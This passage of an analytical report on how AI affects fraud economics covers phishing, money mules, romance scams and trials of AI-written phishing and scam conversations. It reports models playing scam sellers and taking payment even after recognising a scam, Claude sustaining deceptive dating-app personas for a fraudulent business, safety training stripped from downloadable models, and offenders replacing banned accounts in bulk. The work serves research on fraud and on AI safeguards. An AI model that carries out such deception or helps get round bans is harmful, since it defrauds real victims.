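The number of conversations rises almost twelvefold, but the number of victims rises only 2.4-fold. Total spending on conversation rises by about 16%, because the scammer spends all the savings, and a little more, on pursuing less promising people. The success rate therefore falls from 21% to 4%, which an observer might mistake for evidence that the chatbot is bad at persuasion. Even if conversation were free, the scammer could find only the 100 people willing to pay, just under three times the original number of victims. A chatbot could exceed that limit only by reaching more people or by persuading some who would otherwise have refused.

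Cheaper conversations also make it easier to start committing fraud. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 produces a victim and each costs $20. A newcomer with $10,000 can afford 500 conversations and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 each, the same budget covers 5,000 conversations, and that chance falls below 1%. Some of AI's effect on fraud could therefore come from beginners who would otherwise have run out of money before their first success.

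The evidence for Herley's account is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Most of the Nigerian emails might come from beginners who copy a familiar format and rarely succeed, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Herley is right, scammers who adopt chatbots should start sending more plausible emails, because answering people who will probably back out would take less effort. If beginners are just copying a format, easier conversation gives them no particular reason to change it.

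### Getting the money out

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) argues that cashing out was the bottleneck for criminals who stole online banking passwords in the United States. Its evidence comes mostly from around 2007 to 2010.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the account holder reports the theft, federal rules limit their liability, usually to $50, and the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who is left $8,100 in debt. The thief needs the mule because a bank can reverse an online transfer but not a wire that its own customer has requested and signed for.

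*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives evidence that mules were scarcer than stolen passwords. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. Emptying all the accounts exposed by this one network would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle.

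Prices seem to support this. Sellers on underground markets offered account details for 5% or less of the balance, so most of the value went to whoever could empty the account. But Florêncio and Herley warn against trusting advertised prices, since they knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale. They had also argued earlier that cheating among criminals depresses prices in these markets, which could explain cheap passwords without a shortage of mules.

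Phishers' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, the four largest US investment firms managed more than $4 trillion but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks, while 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion in transactions that year. Florêncio and Herley conclude that phishers preferred PayPal because its accounts exist to send money to strangers. Weak security does not explain the difference, since PayPal offered customers stronger login protection than at least one of those firms.

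If the supply of money mules limits a fraud, a small drop in stolen passwords does not reduce it, and an AI system that helps criminals steal more passwords does not increase it. AI could still help criminals recruit mules. They often do this by offering fake work-from-home jobs with a foreign firm, and a chatbot could make that offer to thousands of people. AI would do less to stop banks from freezing the mules' accounts after a transfer or two.

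These findings may not carry over to romance and investment scams, where the victim pays willingly. A victim who believes in the relationship may not complain for months, so each mule account could last much longer. Cryptocurrency may also reduce the need for mules, although the offender still has to turn it into ordinary money. An estimate for one of these frauds would need the current price of a mule account and how much money can pass through it before a bank closes it.

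The market for goods advertised in spam provides a more direct test of whether payment is the limiting step. Most customers received something for their money, so it was not fraud in the sense used here, but the sellers, like fraudsters, depended on bulk email and on banks that were reluctant to serve them. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica watches and software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised.

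Levchenko and colleagues judge each step by what it costs a seller to replace a lost resource, including the sales missed in the meantime. By this measure, a step can have few suppliers without being the limiting one. A single company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a seller who lost a domain could buy another for about a dollar. Setting up a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study, and although many sellers changed banks, only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

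Trademark owners and card networks soon began to close these accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the effects by placing further orders. Complaints covered every seller of counterfeit software and each new account they opened, and most of that trade collapsed. Online pharmacies faced a less thorough campaign and mostly found other banks. The researchers could no longer buy from the seller in four of the 32 cases where a pharmacy account drew a complaint, compared with six of 16 for software. Payment therefore limited both trades, but severely only when sellers lost accounts faster than they could replace them.

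Customers can also be unwilling to change how they pay. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal and moved to Bitcoin, customers who had used regulated payment methods rarely switched. Fraud victims may be easier to persuade to switch, because a scammer can talk them through the new payment method, and a chatbot could take over that task.

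### Running out of victims

Even with unlimited labour and accounts, offenders compete for the same victims. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. Money that one phisher steals is no longer available to the others, and victims are likely to be more careful afterwards. More phishing increases the total stolen up to a point, after which phishers use up victims faster than new ones appear and the total falls.

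New phishers keep arriving until the average takings from an hour of phishing equal the cost of that hour, including the wage they could have earned elsewhere. A single gang that controlled all phishing would stop before that point, but independent phishers have no reason to.

An invented example shows what happens when AI lowers that cost. Suppose the first phishers make $100 an hour, and average takings fall by $1 an hour for every 1,000 hours phishers work in total each year. The table shows the point at which new phishers stop joining.

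| Cost of an hour | Hours worked per year | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |
| $10 | 90,000 | $0.9 million |

Phishers work more hours each time the cost falls, but the total stolen rises at first and then drops. Halving the cost from $80 to $40 increases losses by half, but halving it again to $20 cuts them by a third. The effect of cheaper phishing therefore depends on how heavily phishers already exploit the pool of victims.

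Herley and Florêncio believe that phishing had passed its peak by 2008. Two-thirds of Americans in one survey had already received phishing emails, so phishers had no large untouched population left to target. On this view, automation reduces total losses, and a growing number of phishing emails is a sign that phishers are struggling.

Their estimate of the money involved is less reliable. They multiplied the number of victims by a median loss of $200 to get US phishing losses of about $61 million a year, far below the billions in a widely quoted survey. A median is the wrong figure for calculating a total when a few people lose very large sums. The survey's average of $886 would give about $270 million. They chose the median because a few exaggerated answers can distort an average. That is a fair concern, but the range of possible totals remains wide.

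Even if phishing is past its peak, romance and investment scams may not be. Many people have deleted a phishing email, but far fewer have been courted by a scammer for months, because that work is so expensive. These scams may be closer to the top row of the table, where lower costs increase losses. The model also treats the number of potential victims as fixed. A chatbot increases that number if it writes fluently in a language scammers used to neglect or fools people who would have noticed a clumsy message.

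### Signs of a wrong choice

Suppose an analyst decides that labour limits romance scams and uses the 1.92 figure to predict a 92% rise in losses. Scammers adopt chatbots, but losses rise by only 10%. The analyst may have chosen the wrong step, and other changes in the market can help identify the right one.

| Limiting step | Attempts | Takings per attempt | Price of mule accounts | Total losses |
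|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Rise | Fall somewhat | Rises a little | Rise |
| Cash-out | Rise at first | Fall | Rises sharply | Barely change |
| Supply of victims | Rise | Fall sharply | Barely changes | Barely change or fall |

If accounts are scarce, scammers with more willing victims than they can collect from will bid up the price of accounts, and money launderers can demand a larger share of each payment. If victims are scarce, scammers will approach people they used to ignore and earn less from each attempt, but will have no reason to pay more for accounts. Attempts rise in all three cases, at least at first, so a surge in scam messages is almost no help in identifying which step is the limit. If attempts do not rise, the more likely explanation is that few scammers have changed how they work.

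A correct choice of limiting step can also go out of date. The group with enough accounts for 120 frauds a month was short of labour until it got a chatbot, and is now short of accounts. A better chatbot would add nothing to its output. A cheaper way to recruit mules would have made no difference before, but could now raise output by up to 60%.

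## Measuring how AI changes the cost and success of an attempt

If labour limits a fraud, the effect of AI depends on how much work a chatbot saves on each attempt and how often the attempt still succeeds. In the profit equation, these are changes in c, the cost of an attempt, and s, the chance that the victim agrees to pay. The ideal experiment would give a chatbot to half of a group of scammers, then compare the two halves by hours worked and money taken. No ethics board would approve it, so researchers replace the payment with a harmless action, such as clicking a link, installing an app or giving to charity.

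### A trial of personalised phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran an early trial of this kind and put the results into a model of phishing profits. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities. The participants stated their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

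- The control group received an ordinary spam email from the researchers' own inboxes, which they had edited until email programs stopped blocking it.
- The expert group received an email that specialists had written using published advice on persuasion. It offered work as a research assistant.
- The AI group received emails from an automated tool that searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a message to match, mostly using the models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
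- The last group received emails from the same tool, but a person could correct the profile or the text before the message went out.

In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of people who received emails written by experts, 54% for emails written by AI alone and 56% for emails written by AI with human help. The AI tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. The human helpers changed the text of about half the emails, usually by only a few words, and their work made little difference to the click rate.

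These results suggest that AI saves time for an offender who already writes as well as the experts, but doesn't make their emails more successful. The gain looks enormous for someone who would otherwise have sent the spam email, though the comparison may exaggerate it. The spam email printed in the paper asked people to pay $320 for a workshop starting in February 2024, while the expert email offered a position with a deadline in November 2024. If all the emails went out that autumn, the control group was invited to a workshop that had ended months earlier. A beginner with a better offer and no AI might have done much better than 12%.

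The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and the experts extends roughly 28 percentage points in either direction, so either could have been much better than the other. A formatting error may have raised the experts' click rate, which might otherwise have been nearer 40%. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on to the end of the message instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version.

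### From clicks to profit

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues value each successful phish at $136, an industry figure, and assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. An email from the AI tool then brings in, on average,

$$0.538 \times 0.0235 \times \$136 \approx \$1.72$$

An offender who could instead work for $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in the model, would earn $1.72 in about 19 minutes, so the email is worth sending only if it takes less time than that. Heiding and colleagues assign 30 minutes to an expert email and one minute to an AI email, so only the AI email is worth sending. The profits below are what remains after subtracting the wage.

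| | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI alone | AI with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Time per email | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4.4 min |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Hourly profit, Russian wage ($5.47) | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |
| Hourly profit, US wage ($34.55) | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |

Every column except the last can be reproduced from the figures above. For AI with a human, the hourly profits correspond to about 2.5 minutes per email, not 4.4. Averaging the hourly profit across individual emails might explain the gap.

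The break-even time depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a payment. Heiding and colleagues try three values, and the next table gives the break-even time for each, ignoring the few cents of other costs.

| Share of clicks that pay | Revenue per AI email | Break-even time, Russian wage | Break-even time, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | 5 min | Under 1 min |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | 19 min | 3 min |
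| 7.9% | $5.78 | 63 min | 10 min |

At the highest share and the Russian wage, even the 30-minute expert email is profitable, at about $6 an hour, compared with $339 an hour for AI. This is probably the source of the paper's claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The difference in profit per email is much smaller, with about $5.64 for AI and $3.05 for the expert. The 50-fold figure applies to a scammer who has more targets than time, while AI would less than double the profit of one who has a short list of targets and plenty of time.

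Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the middle payment rate and the Russian wage, an offender would have to send about 10,200 emails to recover that sum, or about 54,000 at the lowest rate. A mass phisher could easily send that many, but someone who targets the finance departments of a few dozen companies could not, and would need to buy a tool or use an ordinary chatbot.

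### Thirty minutes for a shared email

The weakest number in the model is the 30 minutes of labour per email for the expert group, because the experts wrote one email and sent it to all the recipients in that group. If writing it took 30 minutes, the labour came to about 1.2 minutes per recipient. With that correction, the experts' hourly profit at the Russian wage rises from -$2 to about $81, not far below the $95 for AI.

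The 30 minutes is closer to the time a person needs to research and write an email for one target. When the researchers did the AI tool's work themselves for four targets, they spent an average of 23 minutes on research and 10 on writing. Their model therefore combines the click rate of an email shared across targets with roughly the labour cost of individual emails. Nobody tested how many people would click on an email that a human had researched for them alone.

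Heiding and colleagues argue that the shared email worked because the recipients were all students or researchers, and that it would do worse with a larger, more varied audience. That is reasonable for recipients with little in common, but scammers can choose people who share something, such as customers of one bank, and send them all the same message. AI saves scammers the most work when the recipients have little in common or when the fraud requires details about one person, as business email compromise often does.

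The same problem explains why ordinary phishing loses money at every payment rate in the first table, even though it is among the most common frauds. Heiding and colleagues assume each email takes 15 minutes, but a spammer can send one message to thousands of people. At ten seconds per recipient, their formula would make ordinary spam worth $123 an hour at the Russian wage, which is more than AI spear phishing earns. That cannot be right either, because profits that high would attract many new spammers. Real spam probably has a click rate far below 12%, because filters catch much of it, whereas the researchers had adjusted their emails to get through.

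The payment rate is a guess too. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate businesses' websites become customers, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. They also applied the same rate to every kind of email. If Herley's argument about Nigerian scammers applies here, this favours polished emails, because people who click on a clumsy one may be unusually gullible and so more likely to pay. The spam email and an AI email would produce the same number of victims if 2.35% of people who clicked on the spam email paid but only 0.5% of those who clicked on the AI email did.

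Finally, the model includes no time for turning a click into a payment, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledge makes all their profits too high. If each click required ten minutes of a person's time, an AI email would take about 6.4 minutes on average, and the hourly profit at the Russian wage would fall from $95 to about $10. A tool that automates the email but not the follow-up moves the work to a later stage of the fraud. The model also omits blocked payments, cash-out costs and the risk of arrest.

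The time saved is the most useful result for estimating uplift. Researching and writing an individual email took about 34 minutes by hand and less than three with the tool and a human editor, a saving of 92%. Four targets is a small sample, but an error of a few minutes would hardly change the result. The figure applies to frauds in which offenders already research each victim, and would greatly overstate the saving for someone who sends everyone the same text.

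### Success rates without a human comparison

Later experiments have tested other victims and kinds of message. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11% of the volunteers, clicked a link. The rate per email was only about 4.5%, because most volunteers received more than one. One email offered free coffee at a charity event, which is much less personal than a message about the recipient's own research.

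Replacing 54% with 4.5% in the earlier profit model reduces revenue from $1.72 to 14 cents per email. At one minute of labor and five cents each, the AI emails would roughly break even at the Russian wage, although a generic email should take less than a minute. The true rate could be higher, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Click rates also don't measure whether a bank stops the payment. One volunteer, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

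*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports a much higher success rate for ViKing, an AI system that makes phishing calls. The researchers asked 240 people to play a company secretary and gave them invented secrets to protect, such as a password. ViKing got 124 of the participants (52%) to disclose one. In the first wave, when the only instruction was to act professionally, 46 of 60 disclosed a secret. In the other waves, 78 of 180 did. The participants had nothing to lose by disclosing a fictional password, and many may have thought that being helpful was part of the role.

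*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, 2024) showed that voice agents can also carry out the steps of common scams by themselves. This is evidence about c but not about s, because it shows only that AI can do the caller's work.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had AI models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns. The conversations were in Chinese or English, and the scammer succeeded in 4.1% of those in one language and 5.4% of those in the other. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates of success against real people. A model playing the victim may be far more suspicious than a person, and a romance scammer would take much longer than ten turns.

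These results range from about 4% to 77%, mainly because the victims and tasks differ. None of the experiments had human scammers attempt the same task with similar victims, so they can't give the ratio of success with AI to success without it.

### AI against professional persuaders

The best evidence comparing AI with humans comes from legitimate persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, people chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence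 more.

The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so the result does not show that AI would triple a scammer's success rate. Those who gave also gave about 13 pence more. In the profit equation, AI therefore raised both s and L, the sum each victim sends. Participants were also giving away part of an unexpected £1 to a real charity, and someone who does that may still refuse to send their savings to a stranger. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

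The other experiments measured changes in opinion on British political issues and suggest why AI did better. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over a group of debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

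For fraud, this suggests that the gain depends on the role the scammer plays. A fake investment adviser can plausibly send long explanations full of invented figures, but a fake romantic partner who answers every message at once with 300 words would soon arouse suspicion. If a scammer has to slow the AI down to make it seem human, most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could disappear. The AI would then persuade about as well as a skilled person, at a much lower cost.

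### A week of friendly messages

AI could save the most labour in romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted potential victims and built up their trust. The other 13% extracted the money at the end, laundered it, and handled technology and management.

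If AI did all the work of the 87%, and the division could move those workers to the other tasks, output could increase at most 7.7-fold (1/0.13, by Amdahl's law). The real increase would be smaller. Insiders reported that managers gave the final stage only to their most skilled people, and an operation cannot quickly turn hundreds of beginners into specialists. The operation would also need more victims and more ways to launder money.

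Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust by asking 22 people to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent sent short messages, waited before replying, made small typing errors and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) to the human's.

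Participants also reported more trust in the AI, with an average score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the humans (Greenberg, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, *Wired*, 2026). One participant called the AI partner "almost addictive".

However, the human partners were not a strong comparison. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human texter as an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes people from a university who had six hours of training and chatted with participants as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, would probably do better.

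The requests also differed. The humans recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app it claimed to have programmed. Many people would test a friend's app as a favour but ignore a game recommendation. The participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first few messages. Ten of the 32 people who started the study withdrew, so the results cover only those who stayed.

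These results are hard to reconcile with the political experiments, where AI lost its advantage once it wrote at human speed and length. The romance agent kept its advantage even though its messages were only 10 to 30 words long and often arrived after a delay of some minutes. That advantage may have come from attention, since participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages and praised it as a good listener. A trafficked worker who handles dozens of conversations at once cannot be as attentive to each victim. But less committed human partners would produce the same pattern. Until someone compares AI with practised scammers, it would be safer to start by assuming that the two are equally successful and treat a large improvement as possible. An estimate should not assume that AI makes victims 2.5 times as likely to pay, as the app figures might suggest.

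All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. The baseline for measuring a new model's uplift in these operations is therefore a worker who already uses a chatbot. None of the insiders described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They gave cost as the main reason, saying that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a company for access to its models.

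### Falling prices and remaining labour

The price of AI has fallen fast since those interviews. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

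The rate varies with the task and the method of measurement. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold a year on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is first reached, but less than fivefold a year after two years. Nobody has a comparable series for the cost of a convincing conversation, so 13-fold is only a rough guide for fraud.

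Even at that pace, lower model prices soon stop mattering to an offender who still does part of the work. In the phishing trial, an AI email cost four cents for the model, one cent for the web domain and one minute of labour, worth about nine cents at the Russian wage. The table shows what happens if only the model price falls.

| | Model | Domain | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the trial | 4.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 9.1¢ | 14.1¢ |
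| After a 13-fold fall | 0.3¢ | 1.0¢ | 9.1¢ | 10.4¢ |
| After another 13-fold fall | 0.02¢ | 1.0¢ | 9.1¢ | 10.1¢ |

The first fall cuts the total by about a quarter, and the second by less than 3%. At the US wage, where a minute of labour costs 58 cents, the first fall saves only about 6%. If each email brings in $1.72, the first fall raises profit by only about 2%, because the email already cost little compared with its revenue. As in the earlier example of a 90% cut in costs, a saving matters most when the margin is thin.

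Lower AI prices matter more for a system that replaces labour entirely. A romance scam can involve thousands of messages, and an AI agent has to process part of the earlier conversation each time it replies, so the model could be the main expense. A scam that was too expensive to automate in early 2025 might have become cheap to automate by late 2026. Compounds that use trafficked workers would gain less from automation than groups that pay their workers. Greenberg reports that compound managers sometimes also collect a ransom for releasing trafficked workers, and they would lose that income if they used AI instead.

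For everyone else, a better model's ability to work without supervision will increasingly matter more than its price. Removing the last minute of human work from each phishing email would save nine cents at the Russian wage, more than 30 times as much as the second 13-fold fall in the table. If the model could also handle the ten minutes of follow-up after a click, it would save far more.

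## Measuring how far models help fraudsters and how far safeguards hinder them

Fraudsters can make these savings only if the model produces what they ask for and their account stays open. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use them and ban accounts that break the rules. Refusals and bans add friction, which reduces fraud by offsetting some of the savings that make AI worth using.

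### What safeguards cost an offender

For an offender who uses a protected model, the cost of the safeguards per attempt is roughly

$$g = wt + \frac{A}{m} + R$$

Here t is the number of hours the offender loses to refusals, and w is the hourly wage they could earn elsewhere. A is the cost of replacing a banned account, and m is the number of attempts the offender makes with an account before the ban. R is the revenue the offender loses when the model does the work badly or refuses to do part of it.

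Suppose a replacement account costs $30, including setup time. The table compares the cost of bans with the expected revenue from the AI phishing email ($1.72) and the hypothetical romance scam ($75).

| Attempts before a ban | Cost of bans per attempt | Share of phishing revenue | Share of romance-scam revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.00 | 174% | 4% |
| 100 | $0.30 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | 2% | 0.04% |

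Banning the phisher after ten emails makes the fraud unprofitable, but banning them after 1,000 barely affects its profitability. The romance scammer would still profit if banned every ten attempts. The number of accounts a developer bans is therefore a poor measure of the cost it imposes on fraudsters, because that cost depends heavily on how early it bans each account.

### Help with planning a fraud

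Mai and colleagues measured how much useful information an offender could get from 14 models about romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, a form of business email compromise. For each fraud, they wrote two requests for each of their six stages, with versions for a lone amateur, a lone offender with technical skills and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked that the requests were realistic.

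An AI grader then scored the responses to 20,088 combinations of request and model settings on two six-point scales the experts had helped write. One scale measures whether the response contains material an offender could use, and the other whether it provides more than a web search would.

| Score | Usable material | Share of responses | Information | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or the equivalent of a basic search | 67.5% |
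| 3 | A draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or better | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or better | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give offenders relatively little help unless they make an extensive effort to get around the safeguards. The information scores are less reassuring than those for usable material. About a third of responses were at least better organised than the results of manual research, so they could save an offender time even if they contained nothing new.

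Two of the models were downloadable ones whose safety training had been removed. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes the most useful responses almost entirely to downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. That seems too strong, because these two models account for only about one in 15 of the evaluations and so can have produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use responses. The rest came from models with whatever safety training their developers had given them.

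The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Mai and colleagues did not test any model both with and without it. But model capability does not explain the results. The model with the highest predicted score for usable material was a small one with its safety training removed, and larger or newer models did not tend to score higher. The offender's skill also made little difference.

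The study has several limits as a measure of uplift. It covers only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. The requests were fixed in advance, so the results do not show what a persistent person could get by following up on the model's answers. Both limits probably make the models look less useful than they are. The experts estimated what a web search would provide instead of measuring what people found with one, which could bias the result in either direction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study did not measure how long offenders take, so it cannot be used to estimate t.

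### Models that run the scam themselves

A model can also carry out a scam itself. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten current models play the seller in the delivery-fee scam. She gave them ordinary instructions and did not try to defeat their safeguards. Each model held 120 conversations with a buyer, played by another copy of the same model. The seller asked for $70 in advance, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery.

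The buyer paid something in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). xAI's Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, while the most compliant model refused once and got a payment in 104 of its 120. The computing for both buyer and seller cost about 2.5 cents per payment, but a real scammer would pay only for the seller's side.

A count of refusals would not show how often some models protected the buyer. Squire gave the buyer four personalities, including a guarded one who would not pay a stranger without evidence of who they were. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused to play the seller, but they agreed to take payment on delivery in 59 of their 60 conversations with the guarded buyer. They seldom protected the other three buyers, who paid in advance in 168 of 180 conversations.

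Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to payment on delivery in 88 conversations and got money in advance in only 25. If every payment were $35, a scammer with 120 interested buyers would take in $875 with Opus and $3,640 with the most compliant model. The difference is about $23 per buyer, while a conversation with Opus cost less than three cents. Almost all of what Opus's safeguards cost a scammer is therefore lost revenue, R, and this loss would be largest for a scammer who has trouble finding buyers.

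None of these payment rates can serve as s, the chance that a real victim agrees to pay. Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee in principle, and told them that they were in a simulation. The same model also played both sides, so the results can't distinguish a persuasive seller from a gullible buyer. The trials with human targets are better evidence about s. Squire measured whether models will do the work and how much the computing costs.

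These figures are enough to calculate what share of real buyers would have to pay for the scammer to break even. Suppose banks stop a quarter of payments and the scammer keeps half of the rest after cash-out, as in the romance example, so that a $35 payment is worth about $13 to the scammer. The average conversation in the experiment cost at most 1.5 cents, so the scammer would cover the computing bill if one buyer in 875 paid. If a person had to spend five minutes on each conversation at the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, one buyer in 29 would have to pay. The scammer would also need a listing that the website doesn't take down and an account to receive the money.

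Compliance outside the laboratory could be higher, because the models sometimes suspected a test, and those that did mostly declined to run the scam. In 472 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. It took the money anyway in 133 of these, sometimes after concluding that it would deliver the furniture.

### Information and labour

Mai and colleagues found little help for fraudsters when they tested whether a model would give a criminal useful information, but Squire found a lot when testing whether a model would do the criminal's work.

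An offender needs most information only once but needs labour for every victim. Suppose a chatbot saves a group 20 hours of research into how a scam works, which is just over a minute per conversation across 1,000 conversations. If it also saves two hours on every conversation, it saves another 2,000 hours. An established group probably knows how to run its scam already, so information matters mainly to newcomers. In the estimate, the results of Mai and colleagues affect how many people take up fraud, while Squire's affect the cost of an attempt and so how many attempts each offender makes.

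Safeguards are also better suited to withholding information than to withholding labour, such as writing messages to buyers. A request for help with identity theft may reveal the user's intent, but a seller's message about furniture delivery times looks the same whether or not the furniture exists. Detecting the fraud requires information about the whole scheme, and the model often has only part of it.

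The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but they also differ in other ways. Squire's models are about a year newer, and the studies have no model in common. Mai and colleagues graded the text of responses, while Squire recorded what happened to the buyer's money. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

### What bans reveal

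AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban show how real offenders use models. The largest fraud case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that charged customers to keep chatting, and it used Claude to play most of the people those customers met. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 customers. If a person could send one message a minute for 12 hours a day, the company would have needed about 230 people to send that many.

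Claude stayed in character in practically all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, because no single conversation revealed the business behind it. This is strong evidence that refusals do little to prevent fraud carried out through conversation. The business still paid real people to make video calls, which helped convince customers that the apps were genuine. It used other developers' models to suggest replies for these workers to use and to produce pictures.

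Elsewhere, AI mostly supports work that people still do. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), offenders were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that combined an automated chatbot with staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Targeted advertising seems to have been an important reason people responded, so the supply of targets may have limited this fraud more than the work of writing messages did.

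These cases cannot show how much fraud AI causes. They rarely include a reliable figure for losses, and none includes a baseline. They are also a selected sample. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking, choosing only those with enough detail to analyse. Offenders who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't appear in any company's reports.

A rise in bans could mean more fraud or better detection, and detection can depend on luck or outside help. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and other scams. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp.

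The reports are better evidence of what happens after a ban. In a case Anthropic describes, the operator of an AI platform for biologists regained access within days and was working from new accounts within weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that some hackers pool accounts with several AI companies and replace them in bulk. For such groups, a ban is a recurring business expense. Fraud groups with similar resources could presumably do the same, though a scammer with one account and little technical skill would find it harder.

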